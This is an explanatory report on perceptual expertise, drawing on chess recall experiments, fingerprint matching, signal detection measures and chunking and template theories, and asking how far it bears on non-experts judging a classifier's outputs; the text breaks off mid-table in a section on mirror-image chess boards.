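# Perceptual expertise and its limits: why experts read familiar material better, and what this means for non-experts judging machine-learning outputs

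## What perceptual expertise is and how it is measured

People who grew up with Arabic numerals know at once that a handwritten 2 with a loop in it is still a 2, and that an 8, which also has a loop, is not. Shown several handwritten symbols that resemble *mūru*, the number 3 in the southern Indian script Kannada, the same people cannot tell which are sloppy versions of it and which are a different number. Both examples come from *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), a study of how people judge the outputs of a machine-learning model. These readers have a sense of how much an Arabic numeral can vary before it becomes a different symbol, but they lack that sense for Kannada numerals.

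Perceptual expertise is skill, gained through experience, at seeing, comparing or recognising one class of material. That class is called the person's domain. It may be chess positions, fingerprints, chest X-rays, birds or something as familiar as the digits 0 to 9, so nearly everybody is an expert in something. A novice in a given study is a participant with little or no experience of the domain being tested. The same person can therefore be an expert in one study and a novice in another.

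Tanaka and Taylor used this design in a 1991 experiment, which Tanaka and Philibert describe in *The Expertise of Perception* (2022). They showed pictures of birds and dogs to birdwatchers and dog experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Outside their own domain, the experts used the everyday word, "bird" or "dog", 76% of the time. Within it, the birdwatchers gave a more specific name, such as "robin", 74% of the time, and the dog experts did so 40% of the time. Both groups also confirmed the specific name as quickly as the everyday one in their own domain, but not in the other. Because the same people were tested in both domains, differences in schooling or motivation cannot explain the result.

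Transfer is the effect of skill or training in one task or domain on performance in another. Skill can transfer to some tasks but not others. Radiologists' skill carries over to finding small, faint dots in test X-rays but not to finding hidden targets in ordinary pictures, according to the review *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*.

The model in Ford and Keane's study is a classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a set of classes, here the ten digits. An output with the wrong class is a misclassification. Participants had to judge whether the classifier had labelled each item correctly, both in their own script and in one they had never learned.

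### Seeing, remembering and judging

At least three abilities go under the name of expertise, and writers often use a test of one as evidence for another.

One mark of perceptual expertise is seeing more at a glance. In a study that Tanaka and Philibert also cover, Curby and Gauthier flashed a picture of a car for between 12 milliseconds and a full second, then showed a second car and asked whether the two were the same model. Car experts beat chance after about 48 milliseconds, while novices needed 118 to do as well. Even with a full second to look, novices levelled off well below the experts, so the experts' advantage is not only speed. Radiologists seem to have a similar ability. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, a review, discusses how they rapidly take in the "gestalt" of an image from its overall properties.

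Remembering more is different from seeing better, and it involves two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds a little information for about 15 to 20 seconds, unless the person keeps rehearsing it. Long-term memory holds much more and lasts. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives the capacity of short-term memory as about four chunks, down from an older estimate of seven. A chunk is a familiar group of elements that a person has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit, so someone with more knowledge can fit more into the same four chunks. Car experts can hold more cars in mind than novices can, but not when the cars are upside down. The famous chess experiments, in which players look at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild it, also test memory. Better perception may contribute to a good score on such a test, since people can't remember what they didn't take in.

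Experts can also be better at making judgements, such as whether two fingerprints came from the same finger or whether a scan shows a tumour. Employers usually hire experts for this skill, and an expert can have it without having a better memory for the material. Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, gave working fingerprint examiners and students several versions of the matching task. With both prints on screen, for either 2 or 60 seconds, examiners were right 87% of the time and students 64%. When one print vanished and the other appeared five seconds later, examiners were right 68% of the time and students 54%. In a third version, participants studied 50 prints, did word puzzles for five minutes, and then saw new impressions and had to say which came from fingers whose prints they had studied. Examiners scored 54% and students 52%, where guessing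 would have given 50%.

So years of comparing prints had not given the examiners a detectably better long-term memory for prints, though the test was so hard for everyone that it could easily have missed a modest advantage. *Early Visual Processing and Perception Processes in Object Discrimination Learning* cites similar findings from medicine, where radiologists and cytologists (who examine cells) remembered images from their own field only slightly better than lay people did, and far worse than people remember everyday scenes. A recall score is poor evidence of how well someone would catch an error, and vice versa.

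### Sensitivity, or d′

The percentage of correct answers is a flawed measure of judgement because it mixes how well people can tell two kinds of case apart with how inclined they are to give one answer rather than the other. Signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, separates the two.

Suppose the task is to say "match" or "no match". The hit rate is the proportion of true matches to which a person says "match". The false-alarm rate is the proportion of non-matches to which the same person also says "match". Sensitivity is then

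d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point with that proportion of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) is 0. Someone with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84, and a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68.

The idea behind the formula is that every pair of prints gives the observer some impression of likeness, and the observer says "match" when that impression is strong enough. True matches give stronger impressions on average, but some non-matching pairs look more alike than some true matches. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the observer cannot tell matches from non-matches. An observer who starts saying "match" on weaker impressions will get more hits but also more false alarms, and d′ will not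 change. To get more hits and fewer false alarms, the observer has to become better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

| Case | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 |
| Same sensitivity, readier to say "match" | 93% | 42% | 76% | 1.68 |
| Examiners, prints five seconds apart (Thompson and Tangen) | 54% | 18% | 68% | about 1.0 |
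| Students, same task | 62% | 55% | 54% | about 0.2 |

The lower two rows compare the students with the examiners, using d′ calculated from the group averages. The students said "match" to more than half of all pairs, while the examiners were cautious and said "different" to most. Looking only at true matches would therefore make the students seem at least as good as the examiners.

This difficulty is worse when people judge a classifier's outputs. Someone who approves every output of a classifier that is right 96% of the time will also be right 96% of the time, but will catch none of its errors.

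d′ has its own weak spot. It is independent of the observer's caution only if both sets of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal spread is often doubtful and that simple yes/no answers cannot confirm it. Some researchers therefore prefer a related measure, A′, which makes no assumption about the shape of the curves and typically runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

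### Three ways of making material unfamiliar

To find out what an expert's advantage depends on, researchers take the familiarity away. They have done this in three quite different ways.

The oldest test of perceptual expertise is to scramble the expert's own material, for example by placing the pieces of a chess position on the board at random. This keeps the elements but removes their usual arrangement. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* reports that fingerprint examiners search efficiently for useful features in intact prints but not in scrambled ones. If scrambling shrinks an expert's advantage, the advantage must have depended on the structure of the material and not just on sharp eyes or a good general memory. The test helps show what the skill consists of, but not whether it transfers to other material, such as from chess to X-rays.

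To test directly whether expertise transfers, researchers have to give experts intact material from outside their domain. Searston and Tangen (2017), in *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, gave fingerprint examiners upside-down faces, which hardly anyone has practice in telling apart. The result of such a test depends heavily on the comparison group. Their examiners were about 40 years old on average, and their novices were undergraduates of about 20. Professionals may also try harder than students who take part for course credit, and people with a good eye for patterns may be more likely to become examiners. Any of these factors, rather than experience with fingerprints, could create or mask a difference between the groups on faces.

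The remaining method needs no specialists. Researchers compare how well ordinary people perform on a class that everyone has learned and on one that nobody has, as in the Kannada studies. This measures how much worse people perform without experience, which is the practical question when a lay person has to check a model's output. It does not test whether specialists carry anything over from one field to another. The unfamiliar script might also be harder for anybody to read, which researchers could check by testing people who read Kannada.

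### "An advantage that disappears"

Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make models' outputs understandable to people, have adopted a short version of these findings. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) write that experts develop superior perceptual processes for familiar data, "an advantage that disappears in unfamiliar domains". Their 2022 paper makes the stronger claim that experts and novices do equally well in a domain that is new to everyone.

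The 2025 version of this claim cites a classic chess study for the experts' advantage and Searston and Tangen for its disappearance, and uses the claim to explain why lay people struggle with a script they never learned. These are different kinds of evidence, and the claim may be right for one and overstated for another. This report examines how far it holds for chess players, working examiners, laboratory trainees and people judging classifiers.

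Nearly all of that evidence has the same problem. It is fairly easy to show that an advantage shrinks, but harder to show that it disappears. Researchers usually infer that it has disappeared when the difference between experts and novices is not statistically significant. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). A non-significant result shows only that the data do not provide strong evidence of a difference. There may be no difference worth caring about, or there may be a real one that the study was too small, or its measurements too variable, to detect, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*.

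In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles wrongly treat the finding as showing no effect.

Experts are scarce and busy, so studies of them tend to be small. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a sensible first estimate of the smallest difference of interest in psychology, and estimates that comparisons between groups need 100, 200 or more participants to have a good chance of detecting it. Searston and Tangen had 16 examiners and 16 students in each experiment, a sample size that would detect a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations only about one time in five.

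In one of their two tasks with upside-down faces, the examiners did better by 0.70 standard deviations (p = 0.075). The difference is not statistically significant, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.4, so the data are consistent with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

Researchers use equivalence testing to show that two groups are practically equal. They decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then test whether the data rule out anything bigger in either direction. Tomek and colleagues note that in the standard version, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within those limits. With 16 people in each group, that interval is about 1.2 standard deviations wide, so even two groups with identical average scores would pass only if the researchers had chosen to ignore differences of up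 to about 0.6 standard deviations.

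## Memory experiments with real and scrambled chess positions

Chess masters remember real chess positions far better than weaker players do. Most of this advantage disappears when the positions are scrambled, but a small part remains. For two decades, psychology textbooks taught that masters remembered scrambled positions no better than weaker players, a claim based largely on an experiment with three players.

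### De Groot's recall task

In his 1946 dissertation, published in English as *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), De Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. On one position he compared five grandmasters with five "experts", strong players below master level. The grandmasters calculated about as far ahead as the experts, which he had not expected. The longest line each player considered averaged 6.8 half-moves (moves by one side) for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, and none of the experts did. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters chose better moves because of what they see in a position within the first few seconds.

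De Groot tested this in 1944 with a recall task, in which players rebuilt positions from memory after a brief look. The positions came from obscure master games, and he showed nearly all of them for 2 to 10 seconds. Only four players took part, one for each level of strength: Max Euwe, a former world champion; de Groot himself, who considered himself weak for a master; the 1942 champion of Utrecht; and a weaker player. After each look, they took about half a minute to gather their thoughts, then called out the position or set it up on a board. They earned a point for each piece they placed correctly, lost points for mistakes, and got a few bonus points for partial knowledge, such as which side had more pieces.

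Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each scored 217 of 234 possible points, or 93%. The Utrecht champion scored 68% and the weaker player 51%, although de Groot had let those two look at some positions slightly longer.

The players' comments suggest that they were not storing a picture of the board. In one position, which de Groot later left out of the scores, a pawn stood by mistake where a Black bishop belonged. De Groot, the player in that session, remembered what the pieces could do better than where they stood. He felt sure that Black had another bishop and tried to work out where it was. It could not be beside the king, because he remembered that Black could castle, or in front of the king, because he remembered that the queen could move there.

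Recall of a real position is therefore partly reasoning about what must have been there. De Groot later estimated that a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up a typical position from master games. His experiment also could not rule out that he and Euwe had excellent memories for everything. A scrambled board, which De Groot did not use in this series, helps with both problems, because players cannot work out where the pieces ought to be, but someone with an excellent memory for everything should still recall them well.

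### Chase and Simon's three players

Chase and Simon (1973) added scrambled boards in *Perception in Chess*. Dutch researchers had tried them before, but nobody had published the results in detail. Chase and Simon tested a master, a Class A player (a strong club player) and a beginner. The real positions came from published games and included middle games with 24 to 26 pieces and endgames with 12 to 15. Chase and Simon made the scrambled positions by moving the pieces in real positions to randomly chosen squares.

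In the recall task, the player saw a position for 5 seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board, with no time limit. The table shows how many pieces each player placed correctly after the first look. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) estimated the scores for random boards from this experiment's published graph.

| Type of position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
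|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Real endgame | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middle game | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master recalled four times as many pieces as the beginner from real middle games, but slightly fewer than the beginner from random ones. In endgames, which have less typical structure than middle games, he recalled barely more pieces than the Class A player. So his advantage was smaller when the positions had less structure.

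The master recalled 16 pieces, well below the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players typically managed. Chase and Simon thought this was because some of their positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. When they tried nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, with no exchange under way, the master got 81% of the pieces right, the Class A player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of the nine games within a second, but he recalled those positions hardly better than the others (83% against 79%), so his score did not depend on remembering particular games.

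Chase and Simon mainly wanted to find out how players group the pieces. They suspected that the master saw a position as a handful of chunks, and they needed a way to tell where one chunk ended and the next began. They had players copy a position onto an empty board beside it, looking back at the original as often as they liked. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance, so the pieces he places between two glances belong together. On the videotapes, players seldom left more than 2 seconds between pieces from the same glance. The gap averaged about 3 seconds when they looked back at the original in between.

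The recall task has no glances to count, so Chase and Simon used the 2-second figure instead. They treated pieces that a player put down less than 2 seconds apart as one chunk and a longer pause as the start of a new one.

They then checked whether this rule picked out real groups. For each pair of pieces placed consecutively, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on neighbouring squares, and whether they were of the same colour or type. If players had chosen pieces at random, 32% of pairs would have had none of these relations. In the copying task, the figure was 3% for pairs placed after the same glance and 20% for pairs separated by a new glance. In the recall task, it was 3% for pairs separated by a short pause and 26% for pairs separated by a long one. So a long pause in recall seems to mark the same kind of boundary as a new glance in copying.

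By this measure, the master's chunks in the recall task averaged 2.5 pieces, the Class A player's 2.1 and the beginner's 1.9. The gap was wider for the first chunk each player placed in a middle-game position, at 3.8, 2.6 and 2.4 pieces. More than three quarters of the master's chunks fell into three very common types: pawn chains, the defensive formation around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

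The master recalled more chunks per middle-game position than the other two players, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon had not expected this, because if everyone has the same limited short-term memory, a master should recall bigger chunks but not more of them. They suggested that he might be linking chunks into larger groups, or working out where some pieces stood from his knowledge of similar positions.

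The study became famous for its conclusion that chess strength has no bearing on memory for random boards, but this was the part of the study with the least data. Each of the three players tried to recall only four random boards, two middle games and two endgames.

Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, point out other weaknesses. The master was playing little chess at the time and did worse than other masters on such tests. The players also picked up several pieces at once, so the number that fit in a hand may have limited the measured chunk size. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment with different apparatus, they again found the 2-second boundary, but their masters' chunks were considerably larger.

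### How much of the board players see at once

Masters may recall more partly because they see more of the board. In 2001, Reingold, Charness and colleagues measured what players see more directly in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, using a task that puts little load on memory and needs no knowledge of chess.

The screen alternated between two versions of a board with 20 pieces, showing each for a second with a brief blank in between. The versions differed in one piece, for instance a knight in one and a bishop in the other, and the participant had to find it. Eight participants were experts, eight were intermediate players and 16 were novices who had played very few games.

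An eye tracker followed each person's gaze. In most trials, the computer showed a grey blob in place of every piece outside a circular window around the point of gaze. The researchers made this window larger or smaller until the person found the changes about as fast as with the whole board in view. The final window size is the person's visual span, the area from which someone takes in useful information without moving their eyes.

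The experts had a much larger span than the novices or the intermediate players on positions from real games, but the three groups had similar spans on random boards. With the whole board in view, the experts also found changes faster in real positions than in random ones, while the other groups showed no clear difference. The researchers made the random boards only by swapping pieces with one another, so the same squares were occupied as in the real positions. The experts' larger span must therefore have depended on which piece stood where.

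This is good evidence that chess experts see more, and don't only remember more, when a position has its usual structure. The evidence that they have no advantage on random boards is weaker because the study had only 8 experts and 16 novices. Even if the two groups had identical average spans on those boards, the true difference could still be about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction.

A second experiment, with 40 other people, used a three-by-three board with a king and one or two other pieces. Participants had to say whether the king was in check. Experts took 0.86 seconds on average and novices 1.21. Experts completed 16% of trials without moving their eyes from the empty centre square, compared with less than 2% for novices.

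Half the trials used letters instead of the usual chess symbols, which changed how the pieces looked but not the problem. When experts did move their eyes, they needed more separate looks with letters than with symbols, while novices needed about the same number with both. So part of the experts' skill depended on the familiar look of the pieces. But their lead in speed and accuracy did not shrink significantly, which suggests that much of the skill carried over to the letters.

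### The small advantage that survives scrambling

Gobet and Simon found it odd that masters should have no advantage at all on random boards. Someone who has spent 10,000 hours on chess has seen many strange positions, and any scrambled board will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance. They therefore collected every experiment they could find in which players saw truly random boards, with at least 20 pieces on average, for no more than 10 seconds.

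There were 13 such experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's. If playing strength made no difference, the strongest group would come out ahead about half the time, and the chance of it doing so in 12 or more of the 13 experiments would be less than 0.2%.

Stronger players' advantage on random boards is small, though. Elo ratings measure playing strength, with average tournament players in Canada at about 1600 and only the top few percent reaching 2000. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a real one.

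Earlier researchers had missed this because their studies were too small. Seven of the 13 experiments had ten players or fewer. If the true difference between strong and weak players were 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as large, an experiment with five players in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Gobet and Simon mark just two of the 13 differences as significant, so someone reading the experiments one at a time would mostly have seen failures to find an effect. Nearly all of the nonsignificant differences were in the same direction, but this became clear only when the experiments were considered together.

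Researchers also had little reason to run larger studies. Most used random boards only to check that masters did not have better memories in general, and they expected a non-significant difference. When they found one, they took it to mean there was no difference, the same error that Murphy and colleagues found so common in psychology articles.

Masters might score higher because they guess more often or guess better. If they guessed more often, they should also have put more pieces on wrong squares. Gobet and Simon counted these errors in two of their own experiments. After 5-second looks at random boards, masters misplaced an average of 2.4 pieces in one experiment and 1.0 in the other. Weaker players misplaced more, though these differences were not significant either.

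A likelier explanation is that strong players notice the few familiar groups that remain after shuffling. This fits Chase and Simon's copying task, where even on random boards, the pieces that players placed after a single glance tended to be related, such as pawns standing side by side.

### Scrambled music, programs and hockey commentary

The chess result raised the question of whether experts in other fields also keep a small advantage. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) looked for every study since 1973 in which people with different levels of expertise tried to recall fully shuffled material from their field. They found 45 studies with 55 experiments and 1,401 participants. Programmers studied programs with shuffled lines, musicians saw shuffled notes, and taxi drivers listened to lists of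 street names in random order.

Experts did better than novices in 49 of the 55 experiments. If expertise made no difference, the chance of experts doing better in at least 49 would be less than one in a billion.

Sala and Gobet estimated the size of the advantage using only the 24 studies that reported enough data, which covered 28 samples and 903 people. The average correlation between expertise and recall of random material was r = .41 (95% confidence interval .29 to .51). A correlation of 0 would mean that experts and novices recall random material equally well.

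With two groups of equal size, r can be turned into a difference between their averages, in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For r = .41 this gives 0.82 / 0.91, or about 0.9 standard deviations. With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen expert would recall more of the same scrambled material than a randomly chosen novice about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

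One extra chess piece can be a large standardised effect because people recall so little from a random board that their scores are all close together. When nearly everyone recalls between two and five pieces, one more is a big step compared with the usual spread. The standardised figure therefore reflects how reliably experts do better, even though they gain only about one piece.

The estimate of .41 is probably too high. Sala and Gobet found larger effects in small studies than in big ones, a sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished, which would inflate the estimate. They corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which estimates how many weak results are missing and adds them back. With eight such results added, the correlation fell to .29, with a confidence interval from .17 to .41. That correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and the expert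 in the random pair would do better about 66% of the time.

The correction may go too far. Researchers expected no difference on random material, so they had little reason to hide a finding of no difference. Also, four of the five music samples had only 8 or 10 people, and music had by far the largest average effect, perhaps because of the material used. That alone would make small studies show larger effects than large ones, even if no results were missing. The advantage is well above zero with or without the correction.

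The table below shows the results by field before any correction. The last column uses the formula above and is only approximate, partly because Sala and Gobet had already adjusted many of the chess correlations.

| Field | Samples | r | 95% confidence interval | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games (chess, bridge, shogi) | 11 | .42 | .25 to .56 | 0.9 |
| Music | 5 | .69 | .35 to .86 | 1.9 |
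| Programming | 6 | .36 | .21 to .49 | 0.8 |
| Sports | 3 | .30 | −.04 to .58 | 0.6 |
| Other | 3 | .24 | −.09 to .52 | 0.5 |

The results for sports and for the "other" group, which includes the taxi drivers, are not statistically significant. Each group has only three samples, and its interval includes both zero and the average for all fields, so the results provide little evidence about whether experts in those fields have an advantage.

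Sala and Gobet think music stands out because its material was less random. In Sloboda's experiments, which supplied four of the five music samples, people had to recall five notes, each on one of nine lines or spaces. That allows 9⁵, or about 59,000, arrangements, and many of them will resemble a tune that a musician could have come across. Twenty-five chess pieces on 64 squares allow so many more arrangements that a random board almost never looks like a real game.

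This explanation is plausible but not proven. Shuffled programs also keep a lot of structure, since each line of code stays whole, yet programmers showed no unusual advantage. The programmers also had up to ten minutes to study the material, while most of the musicians had 2 seconds or less, so the fields differ in more than how random the scrambled material was. Two of the music samples also had problems. One included some novices with no musical training, and in the other the novices recalled nothing. Leaving both out lowered the overall correlation only from .41 to .39.

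### Why recall is a limited test of expertise

Masters' recall drops steeply on random boards, which shows that they don't simply have exceptional memories for everything. Similarly, in a study by Chi that Reingold and colleagues cite, children who were good at chess recalled chess positions better than adult novices did, but the adults recalled digits better.

The small surviving advantage is harder to explain. People with slightly better working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) may be more likely to become experts, and they would do a little better on random material regardless of their experience. Sala and Gobet doubt this, because the experts in many of the studies were older than the novices and working memory gets worse with age. Their argument is indirect, and they say the question needs more research. A stronger test would also give the same people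 an unrelated memory task. According to Gobet and Simon, researchers who have done this with chess players have generally found no advantage outside chess.

Scrambling a chess position removes most of its familiar clusters of pieces, along with the opening that led up to it, each side's plan and the position's overall sense. The drop in a master's score therefore does not show which of these the master was using. Lane and Chang argue in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience* that conceptual knowledge of the game accounts for part of the effect, in addition to the recognition of familiar patterns.

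A more basic limit is that chess players don't win games by recalling positions. De Groot noted that his task did not come from everyday chess. In a 1982 study that Gobet and Simon discuss in their 1998 paper, Holding and Reynolds showed partly scrambled positions to players ranging from weak to master strength. The stronger players did not recall these positions significantly better, but they were better at finding the best move in them. Gobet and Simon reply that this does not count against pattern recognition, because a player who thinks ahead imagines new positions and can recognise patterns in those too. On either view, the stronger players had a useful skill that the recall test did not clearly show.

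Sala and Gobet included only studies whose novices had some familiarity with the material. A beginner at chess can tell a knight from a bishop and knows how each moves, and a beginner at programming can read a line of code. The studies thus compare experts with people who know the elements a little.

Comparisons with people who do not play chess give larger differences. In 1927, three Russian researchers showed masters and non-players an artificial chess problem for one minute, and the masters scored three times as high. De Groot objected that ordinary strong players would have done so too, since the task required only a reasonable familiarity with chess. Someone seeing Kannada numerals for the first time is more like those non-players than like a chess beginner, so the gap of a piece or so on scrambled boards is a poor guide to how far that person would fall behind someone who reads the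 script.

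## Theories of expert memory and the computer models that test them

After studying a real chess position for five seconds, a master can rebuild most of it, but on a scrambled board the master places only about one to three more pieces than a weaker player. Chase and Simon explained this with chunking theory, which they proposed alongside their 1973 experiments. Its successor, template theory, has been implemented as a computer program, CHREST, so researchers can give the program the same boards as human players and compare the scores. In *Expert Memory*, Gobet (1998) compared four theories and concluded that template theory fits the evidence best. However, Gobet devised template theory with Simon, and some of the rival theories have stronger arguments than his conclusion suggests.

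### How chunking theory works

Chunking theory treats recognition as a series of tests, stored in a player's long-term memory as a branching network. Each branching point tests for a feature of the board, and the result determines which branch the player follows. When a master looks at the corner where White's king has castled, for example, one test might be whether the king stands on g1, and the next whether pawns stand in front of it on f2, g2 and h2. When no further test applies, the player has reached a chunk, here a castled king with its pawns. Each test takes about 10 milliseconds, so the player can run through a long series in a fraction of a second.

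The player's short-term memory then holds a pointer to the chunk. A pointer works like a page number and takes up one place, whether the chunk has two pieces or five. In the original theory, short-term memory has about seven places. To rebuild the position, the player follows each pointer back to long-term memory and sets out the pieces in that chunk.

Learning a new chunk takes about 8 seconds, so someone who sees a board for only 5 seconds has to rely on chunks from earlier play. CHREST's network grows in two ways. If a pattern matches a chunk but has extra pieces, the program adds some of them to the chunk. If the pattern and the chunk conflict, the program adds a new branch with a test that tells them apart.

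Chase and Simon also thought that a chunk, or familiar group of pieces, brings to mind the moves that usually go with it, which would explain how masters often see a good move almost at once.

### Where the figure of 50,000 chunks comes from

Writers on expertise often credit chess masters with 50,000 chunks, an estimate based on a computer program rather than a count. Simon and Gilmartin's 1973 program, MAPP, recalled chess positions by recognising patterns it had stored. It did better than a Class A player but worse than a master. From its scores, Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated that a grandmaster's recall would require between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. The figure of 50,000 comes from the middle of that range, and Simon and Chase compared it to the vocabulary of a competent English speaker.

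Estimates of how many chunks an expert has in memory depend heavily on the program used. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters built CHREST networks of many sizes and, for each of four groups of chess players, picked the network whose recall of real positions was closest to the group's. The best match had 300,009 chunks for grandmasters and 15,003 for the next group down, masters and experts.

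Researchers cannot infer the number of chunks from learning time either. At 8 seconds per chunk, a player could learn 50,000 chunks in about 111 hours, yet Simon and Chase thought that a player needs at least ten years. Players must spend most of those years on something other than storing patterns. Gobet suggests that they also have to learn which moves and plans go with each pattern, and how the patterns connect.

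### Seven small chunks or three with one very large

Template theory keeps the network of tests but changes the sizes of chunks and short-term memory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots that a player can quickly fill with details. For a certain opening, the core might be the dozen pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares, and the slots might hold the pieces that vary from game to game. In this theory, short-term memory for visual material has only three places, but one of them can hold a pointer to a template.

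The table applies both theories to a board of 24 pieces, using illustrative chunk sizes. Under chunking theory, the master finds chunks averaging 2.5 pieces. Under template theory, the same master finds a template with 12 core pieces, fills its slots with 4 more, and adds two ordinary chunks of 3 pieces each. The beginner knows no groups, so each piece takes up a place in memory. On the random board, the master happens to find one familiar pair.

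| Player and board | Seven small chunks | Three chunks, one very large |
|---|---|---|
| Master, real position | 7 × 2.5 = 17.5 pieces | 16 + 3 + 3 = 22 pieces |
| Beginner, real position | 7 pieces | 3 pieces |
| Master, random board | 2 + 6 = 8 pieces | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 pieces |
| Beginner, random board | 7 pieces | 3 pieces |

Both theories predict that the master will recall many more pieces than the beginner from the real position and one more from the random board. Players should still recall some of a random board, because single pieces can fill the places. Masters should recall more of it than beginners, because a player with more chunks is more likely to find one that matches by chance.

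Recall of random boards favours a memory with three places over one with seven, but only weakly. In the experiments that Gobet reviewed, masters placed 5.5 pieces on average after seeing a random board for 5 seconds, and the weakest players placed 2.6. With seven places, even a beginner should have recalled about seven pieces, though people may not be able to take in seven unrelated pieces in 5 seconds. Recall of a single real position can't decide between the theories, because a few more pieces per chunk would bring the seven-chunk total up to the whole board.

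### What forced the revision

The first evidence against chunking theory came from experiments that gave players another task before they rebuilt the board. If players hold a position only as pointers in short-term memory, as the theory claims, the other task should push those pointers out. In a 1976 study by Charness, players waited 30 seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and some did another task during the wait. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even finding the best move in a different position did not significantly reduce it. Players must have stored something in long-term memory within seconds, which the theory's 8-second learning time rules out.

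Experiments that showed several boards in a row made the problem worse for chunking theory. In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions for 5 seconds each before asking them to recall any. Another team showed up to nine, for 8 seconds each. According to Gobet, most strong players could recall about four or five boards with some accuracy, say 60% of the pieces. For four boards of 25 pieces each, that is 60 pieces, but seven chunks of at most five pieces could hold only 35.

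Chase and Simon's theory could explain these results with much larger chunks, but a master would need a vast number of them to recognise one in most positions, because a fixed group of 15 pieces hardly ever recurs exactly. Slots solve this problem by letting one template cover a whole family of positions. A player can fill a slot in less than a second, though building the template may take hours of study.

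Remembering five boards takes five templates, but short-term memory has room for only three, so the theory must also assume that players link some templates to cues in long-term memory. Gobet and Simon trained one person to associate positions with the names of famous players, and that person recalled nine boards and as many as 160 pieces.

Template theory also predicts that masters will place pieces in a few large bursts. Gobet and Simon found this when they repeated Chase and Simon's experiment with 26 players, who used a mouse to place the pieces on a computer screen. For masters, the largest chunk in a typical position averaged 16.8 pieces, compared with at most 7 for Chase and Simon's master. The players recalled about 2.5 chunks per real position, plus one or two single pieces.

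Using a computer might have made these chunks larger, so Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested 12 people with both a real chess set and a screen. In the recall task, the four masters' largest chunks averaged 14.8 pieces on screen but 7.5 with the real set. Players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks per position on screen, while with the real set masters recalled 4.5 and Class B players (average club players) 4.8. People placed about the same share of pieces correctly in both conditions. Gobet and Clarkson conclude that a hand can hold only a few pieces, so players using the real set had to break large chunks into handfuls.

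However, the measure of chunk size counts any run of pieces placed less than 2 seconds apart, including pieces on wrong squares. The novices' largest chunks on screen averaged 6.3 pieces, but novices got only 17% of pieces right, or about four per board, so some of their "chunks" must have been quick guesses. Masters guess less, and their chunks were far larger, but 15 pieces placed in a row may not all come from one stored pattern.

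In the same study, Gobet and Clarkson also checked the chunks by asking the players to draw rings around the pieces that belonged together, but the results did not match. In real positions, the rings held 3.9 pieces on average, while the chunks from the copying task held 9.8, and masters did not draw larger rings than novices. Earlier studies had found a better match between the two methods. Gobet and Clarkson suspect that many participants had lost interest by this last task and rushed it, and that they had understood the instructions differently.

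### Mirror-image boards

Dennis Holding, the most persistent critic of chunking theory, argued that a master would need far fewer chunks, perhaps only 2,500, if one chunk could serve for every place where a pattern occurs and for both colours. A castled king with its pawns, for example, looks much the same on either side of the board.

In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) used reflected boards to test whether players remember only which pieces attack or defend each other. One reflection exchanged the two sides, so that White's set-up became Black's. Another exchanged left and right, which moves a castled king from g1 to b1. A third did both. None of these changes alters the relations of attack and defence, so players who remember only those relations should recall all the boards equally well.

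Twenty-five players saw each board for 5 seconds, and none seemed to notice that Gobet and Simon had altered the positions. The table shows the percentage of pieces the players recalled.

| Players | Left and right unchanged | Left and right exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Masters (5) | 77.3% | 62.9% |
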